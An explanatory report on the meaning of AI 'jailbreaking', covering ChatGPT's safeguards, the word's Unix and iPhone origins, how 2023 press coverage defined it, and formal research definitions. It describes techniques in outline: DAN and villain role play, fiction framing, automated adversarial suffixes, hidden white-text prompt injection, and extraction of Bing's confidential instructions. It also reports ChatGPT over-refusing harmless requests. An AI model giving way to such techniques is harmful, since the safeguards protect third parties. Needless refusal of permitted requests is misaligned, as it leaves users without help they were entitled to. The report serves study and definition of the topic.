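# What "jailbreaking" a chatbot means: definitions, the rules it breaks, and the shared ChatGPT prompts of 2023

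## Where a chatbot's rules come from, and where the word "jailbreak" comes from

Jailbreaking a chatbot means using typed prompts to make it do something its maker has tried to prevent. The practice became widely known with ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Over the following year, users wrote and swapped hundreds of jailbreak prompts. The most famous belonged to a family called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". In April 2023 the magazine Wired described jailbreaking as designing prompts that make chatbots bypass rules on hateful content or illegal acts. This description is serviceable, but it assumes that a chatbot has one set of rules and that everyone can tell when a reply has broken them, which was not quite true of ChatGPT in 2023.

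A prompt is the text a user gives a chatbot. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, defines it as the initial input or instruction that leads the model to produce a particular kind of content. It can be a four-word question or a page of instructions. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The model composes a reply by continuing from the prompt and anything earlier in the same conversation. Ordinary users can direct ChatGPT only through what they write, so they have to use prompts to try to get round its restrictions as well.

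### The policy, the training and the filter

OpenAI restricts ChatGPT through a published policy, the model's training, and separate programs that check its inputs and outputs.

The published document is the usage policy, which lists what people may not use OpenAI's models for. It is addressed to people rather than to the model. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tweet and Instagram generators. When ChatGPT came out, the rules were still in two documents, one on use cases and one on content, which OpenAI merged on 15 February 2023. The current version took effect on 20 November 2026. It bans uses ranging from weapons development to academic dishonesty. It also bans "circumventing our safeguards", so a jailbreak now breaks the policy whatever the user's purpose.

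A policy cannot stop a reply, but it gives the company grounds to cut the user off afterwards. Much of it also covers things a chatbot cannot detect. For example, a request for an essay on the causes of the First World War looks the same whether the user is curious or plans to hand the essay in.

What ChatGPT will answer depends far more on safety training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. OpenAI (2022) described the method in the post that announced ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model, called a "reward model", that scored replies by quality, and it adjusted ChatGPT over several rounds so that its replies scored higher.

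If trainers keep ranking a polite "no" above a helpful answer to a certain sort of question, the model becomes more likely to decline questions of that sort. A reply in which the chatbot declines to do what the user asked is called a refusal. Because refusals come from this learned tendency and not from looking up a list of banned questions, the chatbot does not refuse every time. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of ChatGPT's release that it would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and that slightly rewording a question could produce a correct answer where the model had claimed not to know. Training the model to be more cautious also made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

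OpenAI wrote guidelines for ChatGPT's answers in July 2022 and revised them in December, shortly after the launch, Fortune (2023) reported. Under them, ChatGPT could give a user an argument for burning more fossil fuels. If asked about genocide or terrorist attacks, it should not argue for them in its own voice, but should describe the arguments of historical people and movements. OpenAI now publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI explains that when a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should therefore put the hard safety boundary ahead of the request. However, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the models that people use do not yet fully reflect the document.

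The filter is a safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that reads a request or an answer, decides whether it falls into an unwanted category, and blocks it or triggers a warning. ChatGPT launched with one. In the launch post, OpenAI named its Moderation API and said it expected the tool to miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless content for the time being. Shen and colleagues likewise distinguish safeguards trained into a model from external ones that inspect inputs and outputs. A jailbreak prompt that gets the model to answer doesn't disable the external filter, which can still block the answer. OpenAI has since expanded its checks. Its *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and human reviewers, along with penalties up to closing an account.

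### Forbidden on paper, answered anyway

These safeguards can be inconsistent, as they were in the harmless case of political campaigning. In May 2023 Semafor reported that OpenAI's written policy banned people from using its models to build products for campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI had just shut down a pitch by FiscalNote, a Washington company, to apply ChatGPT to politics, because of how FiscalNote had described two of its products. But OpenAI told Semafor that it was still building an automated safeguard, a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that looked like electioneering or lobbying.

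Three months later ChatGPT was still producing the stuff. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* relayed a Washington Post investigation which found that users could easily get the chatbot to break the campaigning ban, and The Express Tribune's *ChatGPT easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI policies* (2023) carried the same finding on 29 August. Both date the ban to an update in March. (OpenAI's own changelog has no entry for that month, so the press accounts are the better guide to what changed.)

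As Engadget noted, the policy made an exception for grassroots advocacy groups, and part of the ban concerned producing campaign material in high volume. A single request doesn't show whether it comes from a campaign office, a volunteer or a politics teacher, or how many more will follow. Perhaps no amount of training would have made ChatGPT follow this rule, because the rule depends on facts that are not in the prompt.

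When a chatbot grants a plain request that its policy forbids, the user has broken the policy without getting past any safeguard. Someone who goes by the written policy would count this as a violation, while someone who goes by refusals would say it wasn't a jailbreak because the model never refused. The opposite can also happen. An over-cautious model refuses a question that no policy forbids, then answers when the user rewords it. That user has got past a safeguard but obtained nothing off limits. Wired's phrase about bypassing rules covers both users or neither, depending on what "rules" means.

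### From Unix jails to the iPhone

The word "jailbreak" is much older than chatbots. Unix, an operating system that AT&T developed in 1969, lets many people share one machine. Since 1979 it has had a command called chroot, for "change root", which makes a single folder look like the entire disk to whoever is working inside it. A guide to iPhone hacking from the technical publisher O'Reilly gives the example of a user named Joe in a "chroot jail". Once the administrator has applied chroot, Joe sees his home directory as the top of the disk and cannot reach the parts of the system he isn't meant to use.

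Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories was using the word "jail" in the early 1990s. His paper *An Evening with Berferd* describes an intruder who tried to get a copy of the laboratory's password file in January 1991. Cheswick sent him one, and over the following months built a chroot "Jail" to watch him. In 2000, Kamp and Watson's *Jails* presented a stronger form of confinement for FreeBSD, a free relative of Unix. It was meant for machines shared by parties who don't trust one another. In both cases, whoever runs the machine confines someone else who is using it.

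With the iPhone, the person shut out of parts of the machine was now its owner. Apple began selling the phone, which ran a Unix-based system, in June 2007. For the first eight months, Apple offered outside programmers no official way to write programs that ran on the phone itself. O'Reilly describes two restrictions. Owners could not write to the part of the storage that held the operating system, and the phone would not run programs from the part that held their own data. Jailbreaking removed both restrictions by altering a system file.

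The business press was using the word "jailbreak" by early October 2007. Fortune's *iPhone Apps Reinstated, iPod Touch Hacked* (2007) reported that an Apple update, version 1.1.1, had wiped out virtually every unauthorised program on the phones that received it, and that about two dozen "renegade programmers" had then managed to "jailbreak 1.1.1". Several outside programs were running again by the evening. It said Apple would probably close the hole and wipe them again within weeks.

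Even then, the word's meaning depended on who was explaining it. MacRumors' *Preliminary iPhone 1.1.1 'Jailbreak', Ringtones Soon?* (2007) describes jailbreaking by its benefit to owners, as the process that lets outside developers put their applications on an iPhone. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* calls it an unauthorised modification that bypasses security features and violates the software licence. The US Copyright Office ruled jailbreaking legal for smartphones, as Scientific American's *Apple Warns Against Jailbreaking Following Evasi0n Hack* reported, but Apple continued to treat it as a breach of its terms and a reason to refuse support. OpenAI's usage policy for its chatbots is likewise a company's terms rather than law, and much of what it forbids, including campaign leaflets, is lawful.

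### The word reaches ChatGPT

On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2022) described a game he found hilarious in *A new AI game*. The player opens a new conversation and asks ChatGPT for ideas for crimes. When ChatGPT refuses, the player tries to persuade it, for instance by moving the request into fiction. In Willison's example, ChatGPT first answered that committing a crime is never a good idea and suggested that a user who felt upset or angry talk to a trusted friend or relative, but he eventually got his list. Willison wrote that he had seen people call this process "jailbreaking" the model. He thought it subtly different from prompt injection, an attack that inserts a third party's instructions into text that an application passes to a model.

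One sentence in one blog post is thin evidence, but it indicates that the word was in circulation within four days of the launch. Willison was reporting a term he had met elsewhere, and later in the post he uses it himself without explanation. He doesn't say who used it first or whether they were thinking of phones. The iPhone is the most likely source, because the modern sense of the word developed around it.

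The post also contains a working test of what counts as a jailbreak, though Willison does not present it as one. He never consults OpenAI's policy. The player of his game learns that a request is off limits when ChatGPT refuses it, and wins by getting an answer to the same request a few minutes later. This is a stricter standard than asking whether the final text looks bad, because the earlier refusal shows that there was a restriction to get around.

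Jailbreaking a chatbot resembles jailbreaking a phone in several ways. A company sells or lends a product with limits, and a user who dislikes the limits finds a way past them, in breach of the company's terms. The company patches the hole and users look for another. O'Reilly called the early history of iPhone hacking a game of cat-and-mouse, and Shen and colleagues use the same phrase for the contest between OpenAI and the people who write jailbreak prompts.

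The comparison with phones fits less well when it comes to who bears the risk. The problems Apple lists, such as crashes, short battery life and stolen data, fall mostly on the phone's owner. A chatbot's restrictions exist largely to protect other people from harms such as a harassing message or a working weapon.

The larger difference is technical. Jailbreaking a phone changes its software so that it can run whatever its owner installs, but jailbreaking ChatGPT leaves the model on OpenAI's computers unchanged, and other users still get the same refusals. Those refusals come from training rather than from a lock like the phone's, and a jailbreak prompt is worded in a way that fails to trigger them. Willison suspected for this reason that such workarounds could not be fixed, since a program that works by predicting the next word does not apply an absolute ban the way a phone applies a setting.

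The effect normally lasts only as long as the conversation, because the earlier messages sway the model only while it is reading them as context, and a new chat begins without them. In December 2022, a user who had coaxed a list of crimes out of ChatGPT could expect it to refuse the same request in a new chat. ChatGPT has since gained an optional memory that carries information from one chat to the next. Some later iPhone jailbreaks were also temporary and lapsed whenever the owner restarted the device.

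## How journalists defined it

In a New York Times column of 16 December 2022, twelve days after Willison's post, Farhad Manjoo described people "jailbreaking" ChatGPT, which Manjoo explained as "tricking it into hallucinations or misalignment". A hallucination is a falsehood that a chatbot makes up, and misalignment is a broad term for behaviour its makers did not intend. This is the earliest quotation for the AI sense of *jailbreak* in Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers. Manjoo doesn't mention rules, so under this definition a user who talked ChatGPT into inventing a court case would have jailbroken it.

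By the spring of 2023, reporters were writing less about mistakes and more about forbidden material. In April, for example, Matt Burgess of Wired defined jailbreaking as designing prompts that get around a chatbot's rules, such as those on hateful content and illegal acts.

Taken literally, the definition covers only people who design prompts. Many people who tried DAN copied a prompt that somebody else had posted, which would make them users of a jailbreak but not jailbreakers. The word "rules" is vaguer, since it could mean the written policy or the trained refusals. The two examples could be a sample of what counts or the complete list. If they are the complete list, getting ChatGPT to produce campaign leaflets in bulk was never a jailbreak, however hard the user had to work to get them.

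### Wired and the GPT-4 tests

One of the cases in Burgess's article on hacking was Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa, who tried to get around the restrictions on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to NetSec.news, a security news site, it took him a couple of hours to get the model to produce phishing emails (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to steal from the reader), racist content, statements supporting violence, and instructions for hotwiring a car and making methamphetamine.

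Polyakov also developed a jailbreak that worked on rival chatbots. *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, a summary of the Wired article on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers, lists the affected systems as GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Polyakov called the jailbreak "universal" because it worked on several companies' models. In later disputes, "universal" usually refers to one technique that gets a model to comply with many different forbidden requests, even if it works on only that model.

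Polyakov's results fit Burgess's definition well, since racist text is hateful content and most of the rest concerns crime. The results are good evidence that a specialist could get such material from GPT-4 in an afternoon, but one man's successes don't show how often such attempts work, and an ordinary user might have had much less success. Retellings added little. PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot* repeated the hotwiring example and credited Wired with spotting it, so the two articles rest on the same tests.

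According to SoS-VO's summary, the article also covered a risk that fits awkwardly under its definition, which is mainly about what a chatbot writes. The attacks mostly got round content filters, but researchers warned that companies rushing out AI products would make it easier for criminals to steal data.

### Eight wordings side by side

In February 2023, before Burgess, the online magazine Vice also used hate and crime to introduce ChatGPT's limits, and wrote that users were trying to jailbreak it "like you would an iPhone". The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) called a jailbreak "a creative way to bypass the safeguards" and listed bigotry, propaganda and instructions for a phishing scam. According to SoS-VO's *Jailbreak Trick Breaks ChatGPT Content Safeguards*, the broadcaster CNBC also reported in February on users getting round limits on violent and illegal content.

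In Bloomberg's *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Rachel Metz (2023) used the word "jailbreak" for the prompts themselves, which she described as "intricately phrased". A month later, in the Associated Press article *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards*, O'Brien (2023) more loosely described hackers trying to override ChatGPT's safeguards to make it blurt out something "unhinged or obscene". In the New York Times article *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots*, published that July, Cade Metz (2023) wrote of people getting through guardrails with "clever prompts". Pero used the language of hypnosis in the Inverse magazine article *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, writing that the right words made ChatGPT break every rule OpenAI had.

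| Source | Means | Barrier | Harm or forbidden material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice, February 2023 | Role play | Moderation filters, OpenAI's rules | Instructions for crime, slurs, hateful language |
| The Washington Post, February 2023 | A "creative way" | Safeguards OpenAI built in | Bigotry, propaganda, phishing |
| CNBC, as summarised by SoS-VO, February 2023 | The DAN prompt | Programming controls | Violent or illegal content |
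| Rachel Metz, Bloomberg, April 2023 | Intricately phrased prompts | Built-in restrictions, guardrails | Harmful uses, help with crime, hate speech |
| Burgess, Wired, April 2023 | Designing prompts | Rules | Hateful content, illegal acts |
| O'Brien, Associated Press, May 2023 | Not specified | Safeguards | Anything "unhinged or obscene" |
| Cade Metz, The New York Times, July 2023 | Clever prompts | Guardrails | Hate speech, disinformation, illegal guns, dangerous substances |
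| Pero, Inverse, 2023 | Role play, well-chosen words | OpenAI's guidelines | Explosives, illegal advice, lying, adult language |

Five of the eight mention both hate and crime, and only the Associated Press mentions neither. Burgess's two examples therefore fairly summarize what reporters in 2023 thought the rules were for. Most of what the examples omit is speech that is neither hateful nor criminal, such as propaganda, lies and swearing.

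Journalists described the barrier inconsistently. Vice located it in "moderation filters", but the role play it described works on the model's training, not on a filter. The Washington Post came closest to the mechanism by attributing ChatGPT's restrictions to extensive training. Its list of what OpenAI had taught the model to avoid included controversial opinions, stereotypes, help with crimes, and pretending to know about current events. The last restriction is there to stop the chatbot making things up, rather than to block hateful or illegal content.

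### How reporters recognised a jailbreak

When they came to actual cases, journalists mostly worked by contrast. They reported that ChatGPT refused a question, and then that it answered the same question once somebody had added the right prompt. The Washington Post began with ChatGPT's reluctance to give an opinion on Hitler and the opinion that DAN gave. Rachel Metz did it with picking a lock, which ChatGPT declined to explain on the ground that it was illegal, and then explained cheerfully while playing a villain. Pero did it himself, with explosives, and published a video. This is the test in Willison's game, and it has little to do with the harms in the definitions. (Explaining how to pick a lock is lawful in most places, whatever ChatGPT told Bloomberg.)

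Some of the reporters' examples do not fit Burgess's definition. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Rachel Metz that he had used a jailbreak prompt to get ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament after it had refused. A basketball prediction is neither hateful nor illegal, so this counts as a jailbreak only if the term covers getting past any refusal.

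Alex Albert, a student who ran a website of such prompts, moved further from the definition. He used jailbreaks to get imitations of Ernest Hemingway because he thought they captured more of Hemingway's concise style than ChatGPT's ordinary imitations did. ChatGPT would imitate Hemingway for anyone who asked, so there was no refusal to bypass, and the prompts were called jailbreaks because of their other uses.

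The contrast between a refusal and an answer illustrates jailbreaking well, but it is weaker proof than it appears that the prompt worked. ChatGPT did not refuse consistently, so it might have answered the plain question on a second try. Ruling that out requires asking the plain question many times, which reporters seldom do. Some of the evidence was also second-hand. The Hitler answer in The Washington Post came from a screenshot that a user had posted on Reddit.

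A jailbreak can count as a success even if the answer is no good. Pero reported that one version of DAN would play a hacker and produce what looked like malicious code but was "a bunch of nonsense". A reporter who compares the answer with ChatGPT's usual refusal would call this a success, but a reader worried about cybercrime might not.

### Attempts, successes and texts

These articles don't make clear whether an attempt has to succeed to count as a jailbreak. O'Brien wrote that hackers "started 'jailbreaking'" ChatGPT and explained the word as trying to override its safeguards, so by his definition a failed attempt counts. Vice wrote of users "trying to 'jailbreak'" it, which implies that only a successful attempt counts.

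Much of the difficulty in defining "jailbreak" comes from using the word for both an act and a text. Rachel Metz uses it for texts, which can keep the name after they stop working. Riedl used it the same way when he predicted to her that some jailbreaks would "cease working" as companies changed their models. The prompt that got ChatGPT's original model to answer the lockpicking question appeared to work only occasionally on GPT-4, so anyone counting jailbreaks has to decide whether to still include it.

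Reporters disagreed less about the means, at least until July. Every description in the table that specifies a means involves a person using clever wording. Then Cade Metz reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, had automated the process. Using chatbots whose code was public, they built software that generated long strings of characters. Adding such a string to the end of a question that a chatbot had refused could get it to answer. The researchers were surprised that the method also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose code was private. Metz used "jailbreak" for this too. The strings are still prompts, so they fit Burgess's definition if software can do the designing, but they contain no role play or persuasion.

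The line between jailbreaking and prompt injection was less settled. The Washington Post treated prompt injection as a separate way of manipulating a chatbot, in which users trick it into revealing hidden data or instructions. Its example was Kevin Liu, a start-up founder who got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to disclose its confidential instructions. Willison instead distinguished the two by whether a stranger's text had entered an application.

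Rachel Metz's article contains a better example of what Willison meant by prompt injection, though she did not use the term. Riedl put false details about himself on his web page in white text on a white background, which a visitor would not see but a chatbot would read. A day or two later, Bing's chatbot repeated one of them. Wiktionary does not separate jailbreaking from prompt injection, and defines the verb "jailbreak" as freeing a language model from its ethical restrictions "using prompt injection".

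### Play and crime

None of the 2023 definitions in the table requires bad intent. But the tone of the surrounding text varies so much that a reader could see jailbreaking as a pastime or as an offence, depending on the source.

Albert told Rachel Metz that getting an answer was like unlocking the next level of a video game, and she used the comparison in her headline, alongside a warning about real-world dangers. She also quoted Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society, who placed jailbreakers in a tradition going back to the people who hacked telephone networks in the 1950s. Burrell thought most of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior" but expected less playful uses. PC Gamer promised in its headline to show how to be "a very bad boy". *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*, a Science News Explores article for younger readers, described techniques that make chatbots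 "misbehave" and mentioned building bombs and hacking bank accounts.

The security trade press was grimmer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends* defined jailbreaking as "exploiting vulnerabilities" in chatbots, possibly in breach of ethical guidelines and security rules. Its main source was SlashNext, a cybersecurity company, which found that criminals were building tools they claimed ran on custom language models. Research suggested that most of these tools only connected to jailbroken versions of public chatbots. SlashNext sells protection and so has reason to emphasize the danger, but this finding suggests that many of the tools were less original than the criminals claimed.

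An OpenAI spokesperson told Rachel Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but that it would warn, suspend or even ban users who kept sending prompts that violated its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company was considering paying people to find weak spots, or setting up a network of "red teamers", who attack a system to expose its flaws.

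A month later, O'Brien's headline applied the word "jailbreak" to tests of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, which the companies had agreed to and the White House was helping to arrange. Testers could get a chatbot past its restrictions without breaking any agreement with its maker, so the word as the press used it did not imply a lack of permission.

### The word in 2026

In May 2026 The Guardian released a podcast in which the journalist Jamie Bartlett discussed people who jailbreak chatbots "for the safety of us all". Its summary, which AInauten's *The AI jailbreakers* reproduces, lists hate speech, criminal material and the exploitation of vulnerable users as things a chatbot shouldn't produce. The first two resemble the harms Wired described in 2023. The third is harm to the user, which none of the eight earlier descriptions mentions.

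Other coverage has shifted the emphasis to computer security. *Ob ChatGPT oder Claude*, an explainer from the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, describes a chatbot freed from the prison of its rules, but adds that jailbreaking is no longer just nerds at play and now raises questions of national security. It cites Anthropic's account of Chinese intelligence using the company's models, with partial success, to develop cyberattacks. Kumari's *Explained*, in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, gives writing malicious software and breaking into a computer system as examples in its definition, which does not mention hate speech. The article was prompted by a new framework for measuring the severity of jailbreaks of a model's cybersecurity safeguards. The framework comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

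Journalists have still not settled whether a jailbreak must succeed. Kumari defines it as "an attempt" to make a model ignore its developers' safety rules, which includes failed attempts. The same article also describes prompts that trick models into ignoring their restrictions, "resulting in jailbreak", and cites Microsoft's definition of a jailbreak as a technique that causes safeguards to fail. Both of these wordings seem to require success.

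Newspapers have begun to qualify the word "jailbreak", which they rarely did when writing about DAN. In reports from June 2026 about a disputed weakness in an Anthropic model, the BBC wrote of a "purported" jailbreak, The Wall Street Journal considered whether the flaws amounted to a "full" one, and the Los Angeles Times quoted Anthropic calling the finding "narrow" and "potential". A company whose product is under attack has an obvious interest in such adjectives. But they also fit because jailbreaks now vary in degree, and a prompt might unlock anything from a single kind of answer to nearly everything.

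Those quotations come from Dictionary.com's entry for *jailbreak*, which lists them as examples under definitions that don't mention AI. The closest definition is circumventing "restrictions on access to any computer system or digital content". This fits only loosely, because someone chatting with ChatGPT already has access to the system and wants to change what it writes.

In May 2026, Merriam-Webster's entry for *jailbreak* had a similar mismatch between its definitions and an example. It defined the noun as a forcible escape from jail and the verb as removing built-in limitations from an electronic device, but one of its automatically collected examples was about jailbreaking AI with poems. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries defines the verb only as changing a device, such as a phone, to reach features that a user normally can't. Neither verb definition fits a chatbot, because a jailbreak prompt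 doesn't alter the chatbot itself.

The Cambridge Dictionary's additions for 2023 included "prompt engineering" and "large language model", according to the University of Cambridge. By 2024, Wiktionary, which anyone can edit, defined an AI "jailbreak" as a prompt that frees a large language model "from its ethical restrictions". Like Rachel Metz, its editors define a jailbreak as a text. Limiting the term to ethical restrictions would exclude Riedl's basketball forecast, as Burgess's examples also do.

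### Counting jailbreakers from news stories

Press reports are the best evidence of what an ordinary reader in 2023 would have understood by "jailbreaking", because most people learned the word from them. They are much less useful for estimating how many people were doing it. Rachel Metz wrote of a "small but growing" number of people devising jailbreaking methods, while Pero described a "now-formidable community". Both could be right, because neither phrase specifies a number.

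The figures in the stories count forum subscribers and newsletter followers rather than people who used jailbreaks. According to SoS-VO's summary of the CNBC report, a Reddit forum devoted to getting round ChatGPT's restrictions with DAN had more than 200,000 subscribers. The Washington Post describes the forum where the original DAN prompt appeared as one about ChatGPT in general. CNBC probably meant the same forum, in which case many of its subscribers may never have tried a jailbreak. Albert's newsletter had several thousand followers, who may have been enthusiasts, security staff or reporters.

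The articles offer even less evidence of harm. Cade Metz reported that the automated method could make leading chatbots produce "nearly unlimited amounts of harmful information", which describes possible misuse. Pero came closer to documenting actual misuse, citing the security firm Check Point's account of would-be criminals who bypassed OpenAI's moderation to create phishing scams and malicious software. Infosecurity Magazine covered the tools that SlashNext described. Neither article gives a number of victims or a sum of money lost.

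## How researchers defined it

Academic papers on jailbreaking began to appear in the spring of 2023, and most include a paragraph defining the term. Reporters had mostly identified jailbreaks by the contrast between a refusal and an answer. To measure how often jailbreaks work, researchers had to decide in advance what would count as one. They applied a written rule to hundreds or thousands of replies, so a small change in its wording could turn many failures into successes. The definitions differ more than one would expect, given that the papers cite each other and often study the same prompts.

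### A text with a gap in it

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) gave one of the earliest definitions in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, which went online in May. They define a jailbreak prompt as "a general template used to bypass restrictions". The template is a passage of text with a gap, which the user fills with a question that ChatGPT would otherwise decline. Liu and colleagues call the filled-in version a "jailbreak question".

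This definition suits the researchers' material, which was 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people posted prompts for others to copy. A prompt is hardly worth posting there unless it works for more than one question. The definition also makes counting easy, since 78 templates and 40 questions give 3,120 combinations. But it excludes prompts that can't be reused. Willison got his list of crimes without a template, so by this definition he didn't use a jailbreak prompt.

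Liu and colleagues based their 40 questions on OpenAI's usage policy. They picked eight "prohibited scenarios", in which OpenAI forbids ChatGPT to give a meaningful answer, and wrote five questions for each. They add that ChatGPT warns the user in every such scenario, which assumes that its trained refusals match the written policy. One sample question, under political campaigning, is about the best way to target young voters. ChatGPT was granting plain requests for campaign material in the summer of 2023, so a jailbreak template may have had nothing to bypass for this question.

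Later papers kept the division between template and question. *JailbreakLens* (2024), which presents a visual tool for analysing jailbreak prompts, reuses Liu and colleagues' data and notes that most collections of prompts make the same split. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) calls the user's instructions *p* and the question *q*. In a jailbreak, the model rejects *q* alone but answers *p* + *q*. The paper also requires that the user intends to evade the model's restrictions and that the model could be expected to withhold the answer. Alex Albert's Hemingway imitations don't meet the second condition, because ChatGPT would have imitated Hemingway anyway.

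### The developer's aims

Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, describe a different situation, in which a developer has built an application, such as a translation service, on top of a language model. The application joins the developer's standing instructions to the user's text and passes both to the model. Confusingly, they use "prompt" only for the developer's part and call the user's part the "input".

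They write the normal case as y = M(p.x), where M is the model, p is the developer's instructions, x is the user's input, and the dot joins the two texts. The output, y, is what the developer wanted. A jailbreak replaces some or all of x with malicious text to make the model depart from the developer's aims. They call that departure "misalignment".

In Rao and colleagues' example, a developer has told the model to translate English sentences into Spanish, and a user asks for the Hindi translation of "Hello". If the model produces Hindi, they say, the user has jailbroken it, whether or not the Hindi is right. The example involves no safety training, usage policy or harm. "Malicious" here means little more than contrary to what the developer wanted, since asking for a word of Hindi is not malicious in any ordinary sense.

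This definition is broad enough to cover much that the press treated separately. Rao and colleagues list three kinds of intent: leaking information, producing content that violates the system's principles, and making the system perform worse. Kevin Liu's extraction of Bing's confidential instructions is an example of the first. Farhad Manjoo's definition in The New York Times is closer to this broad one than to Wired's.

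Rao and colleagues also distinguish the attacker's goal from the result. They count a jailbreak as successful even if its effect is not the one the attacker wanted, as when someone tries to extract the developer's instructions and the application only stops replying.

### The model's training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) uses the term "restricted behavior" for anything that safety training has taught a model to avoid. For a prompt P that requests such a behavior, a jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic response to P by sending a modified prompt, P′. The paper's example of P is a question about which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. The attacker works through the chat window and cannot see inside the model, change its standing instructions or edit earlier messages.

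Wei and colleagues count an attempt as an attack whether or not it succeeds, a point the newspapers left open. They judge success separately, labeling the outcome "good bot" if the model refuses the modified prompt P′, "bad bot" if it gives an on-topic response to the original prompt P, and "unclear" for anything else. For example, the outcome is "unclear" if a model is asked about making a bomb and explains how to make a bath bomb.

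They don't grade answers for quality or accuracy, because they are studying how people get past refusals, though they do remark that the answers often seemed informative and accurate. The worthless malicious code that Pero got from DAN would therefore count as a success if it attempted what the user had asked for.

The answer does not have to be harmful, either. Wei and colleagues say restricted behaviours are often harmful, but their other examples include a model inventing personal details about itself. Riedl's basketball forecast would qualify if ChatGPT's training caused the refusal.

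A weakness of this definition is that outsiders can't see what a company trained its model to avoid. They have to infer it from refusals, which are erratic. Wei and colleagues dealt with this sensibly, using a systematic version of the test from Willison's game. For one set of test questions, they kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused, and they ran the models at a setting that removes most of the randomness from replies.

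### Harm and policy together

Shen and colleagues set the most conditions. They define a jailbreak prompt as one that someone intentionally designed to bypass the model's built-in safeguard, and that leads the model to generate harmful content that violates the vendor's usage policy. A prompt must meet all four conditions (design, bypass, harm and violation) to qualify.

This is the closest of the research definitions to Wired's, and it has similar trouble with borderline cases. Shen and colleagues took their test questions from OpenAI's policy, whose categories include legal opinions and political lobbying. A chatbot that comments on a tenancy agreement may break the policy, but it is hard to call the comment harmful. The word "built-in" also seems to exclude prompts written only to get past an external filter. Shen and colleagues relied largely on users' labels when they gathered their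 1,405 jailbreak prompts, so the definition describes the collection more than it determined what went in.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of "prompt hacking", likewise requires output that breaches the maker's usage policies, but "inappropriate" output is enough. ("SoK" is computer-security shorthand for "systematisation of knowledge", and several surveys have titles that begin with it.)

### The definition as a formula

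By 2026 researchers could write the definition as mathematics. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences published in May, treat a language model as a function M that takes a prompt and returns a response. M_a is a model with safety training. The attacker starts with P_harm, a harmful prompt that M_a would normally refuse, and the rest takes three lines:

P_j = T(P_harm)

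R_t = M_a(P_j)

Judge(R_t, P_harm) = true

In the first line, T is a transformation, meaning any procedure that turns one prompt into another, such as translating the request or putting it into a story. The result, P_j, is the jailbreak prompt. In the second line, the attacker sends P_j to the model and gets the response R_t. In the third, a judge checks R_t against the original request. The jailbreak succeeds only if the judge returns "true", which means the response does what the original request asked for.

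The judge does not receive P_j because, Xu and colleagues explain, the transformation may have changed the wording so much that nobody could match the response to the intent behind it. Riedl's basketball forecast can serve as a harmless stand-in for P_harm. If the chatbot refuses to name the winner, the user might ask instead for a scene in which two commentators reminisce about the final. The chatbot might then write a lively scene that never mentions who won. That would be an excellent reply to the rewritten prompt, but it wouldn't answer the original question, so the judge should return "false".

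This is stricter than the test in *Jailbroken*, where an on-topic response is enough. How much stricter depends on the judge, which the formula doesn't specify. The judge could be a person, another language model, or a program that looks for apologies, so two research groups could use the same formula and get different results from the same replies.

The word "normally" creates another problem. A model that refuses a request nine times in ten normally refuses it. But the formula allows T to leave the prompt unchanged, so the one time in ten that the model answers the plain request would count as a successful jailbreak. Presumably nobody intends this result, which comes from treating refusal as a fixed property of a request, when a model can refuse the same request on one attempt and answer it on another.

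Xu and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot retrain the model. Their definition therefore excludes the procedure most like jailbreaking a phone, in which someone with a copy of a model alters it so that it no longer refuses requests.

### What the standards bodies wrote

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a glossary of attacks on AI systems as voluntary guidance. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" meant to get round restrictions on a model's output, for instance by overcoming refusals to enable misuse. "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's main user, typing into it in the ordinary way.

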